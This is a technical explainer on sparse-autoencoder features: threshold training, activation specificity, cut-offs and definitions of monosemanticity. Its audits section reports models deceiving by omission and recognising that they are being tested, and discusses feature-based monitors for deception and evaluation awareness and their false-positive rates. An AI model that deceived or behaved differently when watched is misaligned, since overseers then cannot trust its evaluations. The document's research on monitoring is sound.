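Training can't adjust a threshold by following the slope of the loss, and the L0 penalty has the same problem. If a feature's pre-activation is 1.7, raising its threshold from 1.50 to 1.51 changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active features, so the slope of the loss is zero. If the pre-activation is 1.505, the same change switches the feature off and the loss jumps.

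Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by considering the average loss over all tokens. On any one token, the loss as a function of the threshold is a staircase, but the steps come at different places on different tokens, and their average is smooth. For a loss with an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, its slope is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i^{T}(x-\hat x) \,\big|\, z_i=\theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\; p_i(\theta_i) .$$

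The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of tokens whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold, since a tiny change in the threshold affects only these tokens. The expectation is the average increase in squared error when the feature turns off on such a token, and $\lambda$ is the decrease in the penalty. If $\lambda$ is larger than the average increase in error, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold.

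Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and the penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature is 1. On some borderline tokens, the feature is present and no other feature in the dictionary accounts for its contribution. Dropping it there adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the squared error and removes the penalty of 1, so the loss rises by 1.25. On other borderline tokens, the feature is absent despite its reading, and the other features already reconstruct the vector correctly. Dropping it there removes both an error of 2.25 and the penalty, so the loss falls by 3.25. The two effects balance when the feature is present on about 72% of borderline tokens, because 0.72 × 1.25 ≈ 0.28 × 3.25. If the share is lower, dropping the feature reduces the loss on average, so the threshold rises.

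Even without false alarms, training raises the threshold enough to exclude weak features. If every borderline reading is genuine, dropping the feature adds $\theta_i^2$ to the error, which is less than the penalty $\lambda$ whenever $\theta_i$ is below $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The threshold therefore rises to $\sqrt{\lambda}$. In the two-direction example, if $\lambda$ is above 1.69, leaving out feature 1 at strength 1.3 gives a lower loss than including it, even if the encoder reads it perfectly. The threshold therefore depends on the penalty researchers set for an active feature, as well as on how well the readings separate presence from absence.

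Almost no tokens in a training batch have a pre-activation exactly at the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use tokens whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around it. In the backward pass, which computes the slopes, they replace the step's derivative with an artificial one that is constant inside the window and zero outside it. They prove that this substitution, known as a *straight-through estimator*, gives the same result as a standard statistical estimate of the slope above.

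Lieberum and colleagues used a window 0.001 wide, after scaling the activation vectors to an average squared length of 1. A window that was too wide biased the estimates and made the autoencoders sparse but less accurate. When it was too narrow, too few tokens fell inside it to train the thresholds, and the autoencoders weren't sparse.

In this scheme, the L0 penalty affects only the thresholds. The reconstruction error alone trains the encoder and decoder directions, as in a TopK autoencoder. Gated autoencoders have the same problem with the step in their gate and use an extra loss term to train the gate.

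### How noise changes which features pass

An ordinary autoencoder always gives the same result for the same activation vector, but a tiny change in the vector might make a feature just above the cut-off inactive. Such features are common in a TopK dictionary if the pre-activations around the $K$-th largest are close together.

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 2,048 features for a small one-layer language model and kept the 256 features with the largest pre-activations for each token. The median gap between the 256th and 257th largest pre-activations was 0.0001, and 99% of the gaps were below about 0.0006. By comparison, the smallest random noise in the rest of their study had a standard deviation of 0.05.

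The study mainly aimed to test *variational* autoencoders, which add random noise to every pre-activation before they select features. Baker and Li trained them with different amounts of noise, then ran each token through the same trained autoencoder twice. They compared the two sets of active features by their *Jaccard similarity*, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets of 256 features would score 0.067.

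With TopK, the similarity was between 0.075 at the highest noise level and 0.292 at the lowest. At 0.292, two passes over the same token shared only about 45% of their active features, and 0.075 is close to chance. The noise changed more than the borderline features. In one autoencoder with a moderate amount of noise, 71% of the selected features were outside the top 256 that it would have chosen without noise, and 24% had an activation of zero before the noise was added. BatchTopK was no more stable, with similarities between 0.076 and 0.210.

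JumpReLU autoencoders kept a more stable set of active features. At most noise levels the similarity was around 0.71, so two passes shared about 83% of their features. This makes sense because noise in one feature's pre-activation can switch that feature on or off but can't displace another. However, the number of active features changed with the noise level. The target was 256, but the average was 331 at one moderate noise level and 122 at the highest, where the noise pushed readings below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds.

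A more stable selection didn't guarantee a better reconstruction. Among the JumpReLU autoencoders with roughly the intended number of active features, lower noise raised the variance explained from 68% to 78% but hardly changed the similarity between passes.

These results are a poor guide to how often the active features change in the dictionaries that researchers normally use. The noise was artificial and far larger than the gaps at the cut-off, and the autoencoders had trained with it. They also kept one feature in eight, whereas a typical released dictionary keeps fewer than one in a hundred, so pre-activations may be less crowded around the cut-off in a typical dictionary. The gap measurement is more relevant because it comes from an ordinary TopK autoencoder with no added noise. In that autoencoder, the weakest feature that counted as active usually had almost the same pre-activation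 as the strongest feature that did not.

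## Weak and strong activation, and where to draw the line

A feature can count as active by a narrow margin, so it matters how often its concept is present at each activation strength. This is hard to check for most concepts because someone has to judge every text. Bricken and colleagues chose a few concepts that a program can recognise from the characters alone, and they studied Arabic script in the most detail.

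### The Arabic-script feature

One of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary is active on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, so it seems to track the script and not one language. To measure how closely, Bricken and colleagues gave each piece of text $s$ a score,

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)} ,$$

which is positive if $s$ is more common in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. A string that occurs only in Arabic script is therefore about 770 times as common there as in the data overall, and its score would be ln 770, or about 6.6. A punctuation mark that is equally common in both would score 0.

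Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, about 620 times the script's share of the data. This 81% is the feature's *specificity*, the share of tokens activating the feature that contain the concept. (Statisticians usually call this precision.) The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of tokens containing the concept that activate the feature.

The 81% is an average over weak and strong activations. The feature's specificity is only 25% when it is barely active, and 98% when its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so an activation this weak is still evidence of Arabic script, though three times out of four the text is something else.

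The feature also misses some Arabic script, but in a regular way. In one random sample, it was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places. It also misses parts of characters, because the tokenizer often splits one Arabic character into several tokens. The main feature is typically active only on the last of these tokens, and a third feature is active on the first.

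Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic score (thresholded at zero) was 0.74. If both were simple on/off variables for something this rare, the correlation would be close to

$$\sqrt{\text{specificity}\times\text{sensitivity}} ,$$

and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. That is only a rough guide, because the actual calculation also used the strengths.

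No single neuron is nearly this specific to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script makes up only a small part of its examples. Yet when Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start, its dictionary also contained an Arabic-script feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. The second feature was, if anything, cleaner, with higher specificity at activations between 0 and 1.

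To test whether the model uses the feature, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the MLP activations and ran the rest of the model. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens and better at predicting a full stop, which other scripts also use. The effects were larger where the feature had been more active. The researchers also held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the text it generated fitted the Arabic-script interpretation.

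Bricken and colleagues repeated the analysis for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The features' correlations with their matching scores were 0.80, 0.55 and 0.38. Flaws in the scores partly explain the low values. The base64 score is also high for hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature, and the DNA score misses sequences containing a space, such as "TGG AGT". When the DNA feature was active but the score disagreed, the text was DNA in all but two cases. Measuring specificity with such a score can therefore underestimate it. The Hebrew feature does have false alarms, since it is weakly active on other languages with non-Latin scripts.

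Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of learned features, lists an Arabic-script feature for Gemma 2 9B and another for Llama 3.1 8B. A language model wrote both labels, so they don't show how specific these features are when weakly active.

### The same decline in other features

Bricken and colleagues chose the concepts above because they were easy to test. For a broader sample, they divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 evenly spaced intervals and drew text from each. One of the researchers scored 412 intervals blind, across 162 features and neurons, for how well the examples fitted the overall explanation of the feature. Examples from the stronger intervals fitted better than those from the weaker ones.

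They sampled this way because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you read only the examples that activate them most. A neuron might be strongly active on Korean text and moderately active on HTTP requests, so its top 20 examples would all be Korean.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same decline in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They examined four features. The features for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain sciences came from a dictionary of 34 million features, and those for popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure came from a dictionary of one million.

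No list of characters defines these concepts, so the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each feature. A score of 3 meant the feature cleanly identified the text on which it was active; 2 meant it was only loosely related to that text, or was related to the context nearby; 1 meant it was only vaguely related, or was related to text elsewhere in the passage; and 0 meant it was irrelevant to the whole passage.

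Strong activations of all four features got high ratings, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The text that weakly activated the transit feature included instructions about which holes to put particular parts through when assembling a mechanism. All four features had straightforward meanings, so we can't infer from this result how steeply ratings fall for a typical feature.

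How serious the decline in specificity looks depends on how one averages. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens. On 900 of them its strength is 0.5 and its concept is present 10% of the time. On the other 100 its strength is 10 and its concept is always present. Counting every token equally gives an average specificity of 19%. Sampling equally from the weak and strong ranges gives 55%, and weighting each token by the feature's strength gives 72%.

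One commentator on the Claude study objected to judging features by evenly spaced intervals of activation. He argued that, by the study's own ratings, the median token on which the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge, so naming the feature after its strongest examples misdescribes most of what it does.

The argument for weighting activations by strength is that stronger ones have more effect on the model's output. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the scores for the next token (the *logits*) is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. Bricken and colleagues found that most of the Arabic feature's total activation came from Arabic script. They acknowledge that for larger models, the claim that strong activations matter most rests on heuristic arguments. The claim is also about average influence, so it can't be used to judge whether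 a weak activation on a particular token means anything.

### Why weak activations are less specific

Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned feature may lie at a slight angle to the ideal direction. A small tilt hardly affects strong activations but adds false weak ones. Suppose the encoder direction is 15 degrees off. A concept present at strength 10 then gives a reading of 10 × cos 15° = 9.7, which is nearly right. But something unrelated at strength 4, along the direction in which the encoder is tilted, gives a reading of 4 × sin 15° = 1.0.

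If that is the cause, the false activations should have a common theme, and a slightly different encoder direction should remove them. The cleaner Arabic feature in the second transformer fits this explanation, because it suggests some of the impurity was an accident of one training run. But the second feature came from a different model as well as a different dictionary, so the first model may have represented Arabic script less cleanly.

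Interference has a similar effect, but its false activations come from many features at once. Both of these studies used a ReLU with no added threshold, which lets any positive interference through. Templeton and colleagues add that interference may also affect the model itself, causing it to activate the feature on some of the wrong examples. A better autoencoder wouldn't prevent those activations.

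The weak activations may also be correct. A model could use strength to represent its confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is. For instance, a Golden Gate Bridge feature might activate strongly on the bridge and weakly on another San Francisco landmark. Weak activations do often fall on related things, but this is poor evidence for this explanation over interference, because interference can produce the same pattern. Related features tend to have similar directions, and features with similar directions interfere with each other the most. A feature for suspension bridges could therefore cause a false reading on the Golden Gate feature in text about a related subject.

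Sometimes a feature doesn't match its description because the description is wrong. *Scaling Monosemanticity* says that a slight error in the description could matter little at high activations and show up mainly at low ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one feature is active mostly on apostrophes, especially at high strengths, but not on all apostrophes. Removing it lowers the model's prediction of "s" more than that of any other token. A better description might therefore be "an apostrophe before an s", in which case the feature's inactivity on other apostrophes would not show a lack of sensitivity.

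*Limitations on the interpretability of learned features* argues that even a perfectly learned feature can look hard to interpret. In the one-layer model, a feature's activation has to be roughly proportional to its effect on the logits. If an English sentence ends "the Arabic word for peace is", a good prediction would make Arabic tokens somewhat more likely, and a small activation of the Arabic feature would do this. A rater would count that activation as a false alarm because there is no Arabic in the text yet. Similarly, the DNA feature is active on the mark before the sequence in "5'-TCT", and removing the feature there makes the prediction of the sequence worse.

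Two tests help to separate these explanations. The first is to set the feature to zero and recompute the reconstruction. If the activation was genuine and the reconstruction was exact, the squared error rises by the square of the feature's strength. If the other features already account for the whole vector, the error falls by the same amount. But a rise doesn't prove that the concept is present. If the dictionary has no feature for the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the Golden Gate feature may activate in its place and improve the reconstruction.

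Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding weak activations to zero can improve specificity without raising the reconstruction error much. This is useful in practice but is only weak evidence about what causes them. Removing weak activations would make little difference to the error whether they were real or not, because an activation of 0.5 changes the squared error by only 0.25, compared with 25 for an activation of 5.

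The second test is to remove only the weak activations and see whether the model's predictions on those tokens get worse. They should get worse if the activations reflect a faint presence or a useful small push, and stay the same or improve on average if the activations are leaks. Telling confidence from relatedness would then require controlled texts, such as a sentence that is at first ambiguous between two landmarks and becomes clearer word by word. If the activation measures confidence, it should rise as the sentence becomes clearer, even though the topic stays the same.

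### Choosing a cut-off

The autoencoder already has a rule for when a feature is non-zero, such as a JumpReLU threshold, but that rule is meant for reconstruction and sparsity. Someone who wants to detect Arabic script may prefer a stricter one. The table shows the effect on a sample of a million tokens, 1,300 of them in Arabic script. The counts are invented but match the published percentages. Arabic script makes up 25% of the 200 tokens where the feature is active at strengths up to 1, 90% of the 300 where its strength is between 1 and 5, and 98% of the 500 where it is above 5.

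| Cut-off | Active tokens | In Arabic script | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-zero value | 1,000 | 810 | 81% | 62% |
| Above 1 | 800 | 760 | 95% | 58% |
| Above 5 | 500 | 490 | 98% | 38% |

Raising the cut-off from zero to 1 removes 150 of the 190 false alarms but loses 50 Arabic tokens. Raising it further to 5 removes only 30 more false alarms and loses another 270 Arabic tokens. A higher cut-off cannot increase sensitivity. It usually increases specificity, but would reduce it if the feature's strongest activations were on text other than Arabic.

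The best cut-off depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The weakest group has three false alarms for every Arabic token, so counting it as active is worthwhile only if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. The middle group has nine Arabic tokens for every false alarm, so leaving it out makes sense only if a false alarm is more than nine times as bad as a miss.

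Researchers usually count a feature as active at any non-zero value, which requires no labels. L0 and density are calculated using the same rule, so a researcher who adopts a stricter cut-off for interpretation should recompute both.

The commentator who criticised the interval averages suggested ignoring everything below about half of a feature's maximum, which would leave the activations that correspond to an obvious mention of the bridge. This needs no labels either, and it adapts to features with different typical strengths. But the maximum depends on how much text is sampled. Neuronpedia's page for the Gemma feature draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. For a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens, that sample probably contains no clear example, and the cut-off would be half of some weak activation. A single outlier can also make the cut-off too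 high. If the highest value is 12, the cut-off is 6, but one additional token at 20 raises it to 10.

A cut-off at half the maximum can also lose information when several features together represent one quantity. In the earlier example of six features around a circle, each feature has a maximum of 0.5, so the cut-off is 0.25. A point at 10 degrees activates the nearest two features at 0.48 and 0.14. Dropping the 0.14 would move the reconstructed point from about 12 degrees to 0.

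When labelled text is available, the best option is to set the cut-off on some of it and check the cut-off on the rest. One can also estimate the probability that the concept is present at each activation strength, as Bricken and colleagues in effect did for Arabic. No cut-off is then needed until someone has to make a decision.

Even then, the result applies only to text with a similar share of the concept. In the 2023 data, the odds that a token was in Arabic script were about 1 to 768. They rose to 1 to 3 when the feature was barely active, a factor of about 256, and to 49 to 1 when its activation was above 5, a factor of about 38,000. If the feature behaves the same way in other text, these factors still apply, but the percentages change with the share of Arabic script. In a collection that is 10% Arabic, about 97% of tokens with a weak activation would be in Arabic script. If Arabic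 script made up one token in 100,000, the figure would be 0.3% for weak activations and only 27% for strong ones.

Sensitivity is harder to measure. Templeton and colleagues had trouble because they needed an unbiased sample of text about the concept, and generated text tends to include only obvious examples. For Arabic script, one can search for the characters. A feature for an abstract concept may also represent something narrower than its label, in which case text written to match the label will make the feature look insensitive.

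### From tokens to passages

People usually want to know how active a feature is across a whole passage or conversation, and there are several ways to combine its activations on individual tokens. The *maximum* is the highest activation on any token. The *mean* is the average over all tokens, zeros included.

A feature's maximum and mean activation can rank two passages differently. For example, in one passage of 100 tokens, a feature might have an activation of 8 on one token and 0 on the rest, so its maximum is 8 and its mean is 0.08. In another passage of the same length, it might have an activation of 0.5 on 60 tokens and 0 on the rest, so its maximum is 0.5 and its mean is 0.3. The first passage has the higher maximum, but the second has a mean almost four times as high. The first could be an English article that quotes one Arabic word, and the second could be a Hebrew text in which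 an Arabic-script feature is weakly and wrongly active on most tokens.

The maximum suits concepts that a few words can establish, but longer passages are more likely to contain a false alarm. With the invented counts from the table, a feature that counts as active at any non-zero value has 190 false alarms per million tokens. If these fall at random, a 1,000-token passage without any Arabic has a 17% chance of containing at least one, and a 10,000-token passage has an 85% chance. With a cut-off of 5, the chances are 1% and 10%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain texts, so fewer passages would contain one.

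The mean has the reverse problem. An Arabic quotation of 20 tokens, each with an activation of 6, gives a mean of 3 in a passage of 40 tokens and 0.06 in one of 2,000. The mean also depends on details of the feature unrelated to the passage's content. The Arabic-script feature is typically active only on the last token of a split character, so a text in which every character takes two tokens would have the same maximum but about half the mean it would have with one token per character.

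Templeton and colleagues used mean activation on sentences that were entirely about the Golden Gate Bridge, so averaging didn't dilute the signal. They took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. For every sentence they show, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest mean activation of any feature in the dictionary. Ranking the features this way removed the need for a cut-off, but it favours features that tend to have large activations, and a feature that came second could still be strongly active.

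### Feature activity in audits

In 2025, Anthropic began reporting feature activity in its system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that it publishes with new models. These features represent concepts such as deception and a model's recognition that it is being tested, which have no known marker as clear as the alphabet is for Arabic text. The audits therefore depend heavily on a *baseline*, the level of activity against which researchers compare their findings.

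Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first of these. Its baseline was the same model earlier in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to the summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", were active more often as post-training went on. Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* adds that such features were active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail.

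Comparing a model with an earlier version avoids having to decide what level of activity amounts to recognising a test, because any cut-off applies equally to both. Average strength can be compared without a cut-off, but measuring how often a feature is active requires one, and the choice can create or hide a difference. If an activation rises from 0.9 to 1.1 on every test prompt, the measured frequency jumps from 0% to 100% with a cut-off of 1 but stays the same with a cut-off of zero.

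The model's directions may also shift during training. Suppose an early version represents the concept at strength 4, but in a direction 40 degrees from the encoder's, which gives a reading of 4 × cos 40° = 3.1. If the final version represents it at the same strength but exactly in the encoder's direction, the reading is 4. The feature would seem to have become more active, although only its direction had changed. Features unrelated to evaluations can help check for this, because a poor fit between the dictionary and the early model should affect many of them too.

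Real use is another possible baseline. Anthropic reports in the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. But evaluations also differ from ordinary conversations in length, format and subject, so a feature for long, tidy instructions could separate the two groups without representing anything about being tested.

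In an audit of what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic monitored feature activations to investigate isolated cases in which the model had deceived by omission. The researchers already knew which transcripts contained the behavior, so activity in a deception feature could help explain an omission. But cases selected this way can't show how often the feature is active when nothing is wrong.

Anyone who monitors features at scale has to answer that question. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and looked at features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of summaries, the autoencoder was trained at a point about two thirds of the way through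 the model's layers, on a snapshot from post-training. Its features have names like "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

Most transcripts presumably contain no deception, so false positives could outnumber correct detections. Even with a feature as good as the Arabic one, most strong activations would be false positives if the concept occurred on one token in 100,000. That is acceptable when the feature is only used to choose which transcripts a person or another model will read. But strong activations would be a poor basis for estimating how many transcripts were deceptive.

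TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports hidden awareness of evaluation in 7.6% of interactions. That percentage depends on the rule for counting an interaction, as well as on the evidence from each token. Under the crudest rule, which counts any interaction with at least one active token, a feature that was active by mistake on one token in 10,000 would produce a figure of 7.7% in interactions of 800 tokens, even if the model never recognised a test. Anthropic may have used a much stricter rule, but to interpret the 7.6%, a reader needs to know the rule and the percentage it gives on ordinary conversations.

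## What counts as monosemantic

A monosemantic feature stands for only one thing. An auditor who reads that a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active will probably assume that the feature is monosemantic, but researchers use quite different tests for this. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (Ayonrinde and Millière, 2026, ICML workshop *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning*) separates five criteria. A unit might count as monosemantic because the inputs that activate it are coherent, it reliably detects a concept, a short description covers its behavior, it has a single causal role in the model's computation, or it can't be split into smaller components. A unit can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

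### One feature, five criteria

Imagine a learned feature that is active on the word "the" in mathematical text, as in "Let f be the inverse of g".

The imagined feature's inputs are certainly coherent. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the coherence criterion to the image-and-text model CLIP by having a language model rate a list of short phrases from 1, if they are unrelated, to 5, if they all point to one meaning. The imagined feature would presumably get a 5. But inputs can share a spelling but not a meaning. For example, a feature that is active on every "bank" covers both riversides and lenders. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* proposes testing whether features separate the meanings of such words.

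Whether the feature reliably detects a concept depends on which concept is meant. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) use this kind of criterion in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, where they compare how well activations separate different concepts. Suppose a sample of a million tokens contains 20,000 tokens of mathematical text and 60,000 uses of "the", of which 1,000 are in the mathematical text. The feature is active on 780 of those 1,000 and on 20 uses of "the" in legal definitions.

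| Concept | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| "The" in mathematical text | 97.5% | 78% |
| "The" anywhere | 100% | 1.3% |
| Mathematical text | 97.5% | 3.9% |

The feature detects the narrow concept fairly well but the two broader concepts very poorly. Someone with labels only for "mathematical text" would conclude that the feature fails.

The feature also has a short description: "the" in mathematical text. This is weak evidence that the feature is monosemantic, because "Korean text or HTTP requests" is also short and describes a polysemantic neuron. A bad description can also make a feature look less monosemantic than it is. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a feature whose label doesn't fit some of its inputs. If such a feature responded to the letters "coff", it would be monosemantic but mislabeled.

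The causal criterion is harder for the feature to meet. Suppose the feature's decoder direction is the sum of two directions, one that the model adds for any article and one that it adds for any mathematical text. Later layers use the article direction to raise the scores of nouns, and the mathematics direction to raise the scores of mathematical words. Removing the article direction lowers the score of "function" as the next word by 2, removing the mathematics direction lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 5. Because the effects add up, the feature combines two variables that the model uses separately, and fails the criterion.

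If removing either direction had instead lowered the score by 5, and removing both had also lowered it by 5, later layers would be responding to the combination, and the feature would have a single role. Its inputs, detection figures and description would be the same with either result.

The feature can be split by component, into one feature for articles and another for mathematics. This improves the explanation if the model uses the two separately. The feature can also be split by case. After "by the", mathematical text often continues with the name of a theorem, while after "Let f be the" it usually continues with a property of f. If the model's predictions differ in these two cases, separate features would explain more than the single feature does, even if the single feature passes the causal test.

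### Why only two of them define the term

Ayonrinde and Millière argue that much of the disagreement about monosemanticity comes from treating these criteria as rivals when they serve different purposes. Some provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. Only two are *constitutive*, meaning that they define monosemanticity. One is that the unit corresponds to exactly one variable that plays a causal part in what the model computes. The other is that breaking the unit into smaller parts would not explain the model any better "at the chosen level of grain". Coherent inputs and reliable detection fit most naturally under evidence, and a short description under ease of understanding.

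Ayonrinde and Jaburi had already defined mechanistic interpretability by its causal-mechanistic explanations in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Millière had also favoured causal accounts. His *Research Topics* summarises a chapter he wrote with Cameron Buckner, which argues that intervening on a network is a more promising way to understand it than merely looking for correlations.

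The best support for their view is that whether a feature's inputs are coherent doesn't determine whether it has a single causal role. The imagined feature has coherent inputs but, in the first version, two roles. The loop counter in Lewis Smith's argument against the strong hypothesis has one role and no coherent inputs. A definition based on inputs would classify both wrongly if the aim is to explain how the model works.

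Structural properties of a dictionary can also be evidence of monosemanticity. Hu and colleagues derive a stability measure that indicates whether units are distinguishable, which they consider necessary for a unit to have one meaning. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder, stability had a strong rank correlation (0.71) with their measure of monosemanticity. Still, stability is only a sign of monosemanticity, as is a list of coherent inputs.

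Top examples alone can't establish that a feature is monosemantic. Twenty examples of "the" in mathematical text, or even two thousand, are equally compatible with both sets of causal results above. They make a single meaning more likely, since unrelated examples would have counted against it, but the feature is still only a candidate. Incoherent top examples don't rule out a single meaning either, because the unit might be something like the loop counter. On this view, a large share of the features that researchers have called monosemantic have not yet been tested for the defining property.

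I am less sure that the definition suits every use of the word. If an auditor needs a detector for Arabic script, the feature doesn't need a causal role, as long as it is active on the right tokens. The definition also assumes there is a single variable to find. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith borrows an idea from Wittgenstein to argue that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. That agrees with the causal criterion, but if the use varies with context, someone has to decide whether the feature has two meanings or one broader one.

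The evidence may also fail to identify the variable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that a model's activity can be decomposed into sparse features in more than one way, and concludes that these features are underdetermined as mechanisms. Two dictionaries could give different candidates for the variable behind the same behavior. Experiments on the later layers can rule out some candidates, as in the example with "function", but only those that somebody has thought to compare.

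### Who chooses the level of detail

The definition needs the phrase "at the chosen level of grain" because concepts can be split indefinitely without some stopping point. Smith asks whether *dog* is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether *greyhound* is any simpler. He cites Leo Gao's observation that a wide enough autoencoder could learn a separate direction for every data point, which would be precise but explain nothing.

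How finely to separate the contexts in which the imagined feature is active depends on what we want to explain. If the model predicts a noun phrase equally strongly after "by the" and "Let f be the", separating the two doesn't help explain that prediction. It does help explain why the model predicts the name of a theorem. The feature is therefore monosemantic for the first explanation but not the second.

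This makes the verdict relative to the observer's question, but it doesn't make it arbitrary. Once the question is fixed, the split either improves the explanation or it doesn't, and two people who disagree can run the same experiment. In toy networks, researchers fix the level of detail themselves when they write the list of features into the data. Jermyn and colleagues could therefore divide a neuron's response to its strongest feature by its total response to all features, and call the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999. (They acknowledge that this exact cut-off is arbitrary.)

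Language models come with no such list. *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* asks where the boundaries of a variable like "truthfulness" lie, and argues that people can only check a causal model by seeing whether its variables match their expectations. I think this is a minor worry for Arabic script, because any two people will sort the characters the same way, but a serious one for deception. One auditor might count a polite omission as deception and another might not, so they could run identical experiments on a feature and disagree about whether it stands for one thing.

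A general rule for when a split is worthwhile would reduce this freedom. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey propose one based on *description length*, under which the best explanation of a model's activations is the one that describes them accurately and concisely. They argue that training only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity favors extremely wide dictionaries.

Smith's example of colored shapes shows how the two preferences differ. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes, every input has one of each, and each property is either present or absent. A dictionary can have six features, one for each color and shape, with two active on every input, or nine features, one for each combination, with only one active. A sparsity penalty favors the nine. But specifying a red circle takes the same amount of information with either dictionary, since log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = log₂ 9, or about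 3.2 bits. The explanation must also include the dictionary itself, so the six-feature version is shorter overall because it has fewer directions to describe. With ten colors and ten shapes, the two dictionaries would have 20 and 100 features.

By this standard, a "red circle" feature should be split into its components. The observer still has to decide how accurate the explanation must be. If it can ignore shape, three color features are enough.

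A claim that a feature is monosemantic is incomplete unless it includes the level of detail and, ideally, the variable the feature is supposed to correspond to. Ayonrinde and Millière also want better reporting norms for such claims.

### What a whole dictionary needs

A dictionary with a single feature, for Arabic script, could be perfectly monosemantic, but it would be nearly useless. Zhang and Wang therefore argue that monosemanticity is a *local* property, which belongs to individual features and can't establish whether a dictionary as a whole is good. They think a dictionary should give people a set of basic units for explaining the model, and they derive five requirements from this aim.

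Ideally, features and concepts correspond one to one. Each feature then represents one concept (monosemanticity), no concept has two features (non-redundancy), every concept has a feature (completeness), and no feature goes unused (no dead units). The fifth requirement, per-input sparsity, is that only a few features are active at once. Unlike the other four, it is a requirement of intelligibility, in Ayonrinde and Millière's terms. An explanation that involved a thousand features on one token might be correct, with a clear meaning for every feature, but nobody could follow it.

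The number of features limits which requirements a dictionary can meet. If it has 80 features for 100 concepts, some concepts must share a feature or have none. If it has 120, some features must go unused, or some concepts must have more than one feature.

This assumes that 100 is the right number, which again depends on the level of detail. The dictionary with nine features for colored shapes meets all five requirements if the concepts are the nine combinations. If the concepts are instead the three colors and three shapes, each feature represents two concepts and each concept has three features, so the dictionary fails on both monosemanticity and redundancy. Zhang and Wang accept this dependence and define monosemanticity for a set of concepts at a stated level of detail.

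Their account still detects a failure that both constitutive criteria would miss. In one of their examples, an autoencoder divides a direction for color among several features, each active only in a particular context, such as gendered language. Each feature might have coherent inputs and a single role. But an explanation of one output would mention "color in gendered language" even when only the color mattered, and removing that feature would leave the model's representation of color intact in every other context. Zhang and Wang's pair of features for "the" and possessives, which are active on different words but have similar effects, may be a real case of this failure.

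Judging whether a whole dictionary is monosemantic also requires choosing how to average over its features. Across the dictionaries that Zhang and Wang examined, which had from 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. If those ten were polysemantic in a dictionary of 65,536, more than 99.9% of its features could still be monosemantic, but a noticeable part of every explanation would involve the polysemantic ten. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend separately checking the features that contribute most. Redundancy is concentrated among those features. In the median dictionary, features in the top quarter by contribution had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) as the average active feature.

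Zhang and Wang note that meeting all five requirements would still not show that the model uses the features. It also may not be possible to meet them all. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) finds that autoencoders which reconstruct their input accurately from few features often fail to learn monosemantic ones. This can happen when a sparsity penalty favours a combined feature, such as the French-medicine direction, over separate features for the language and the subject.

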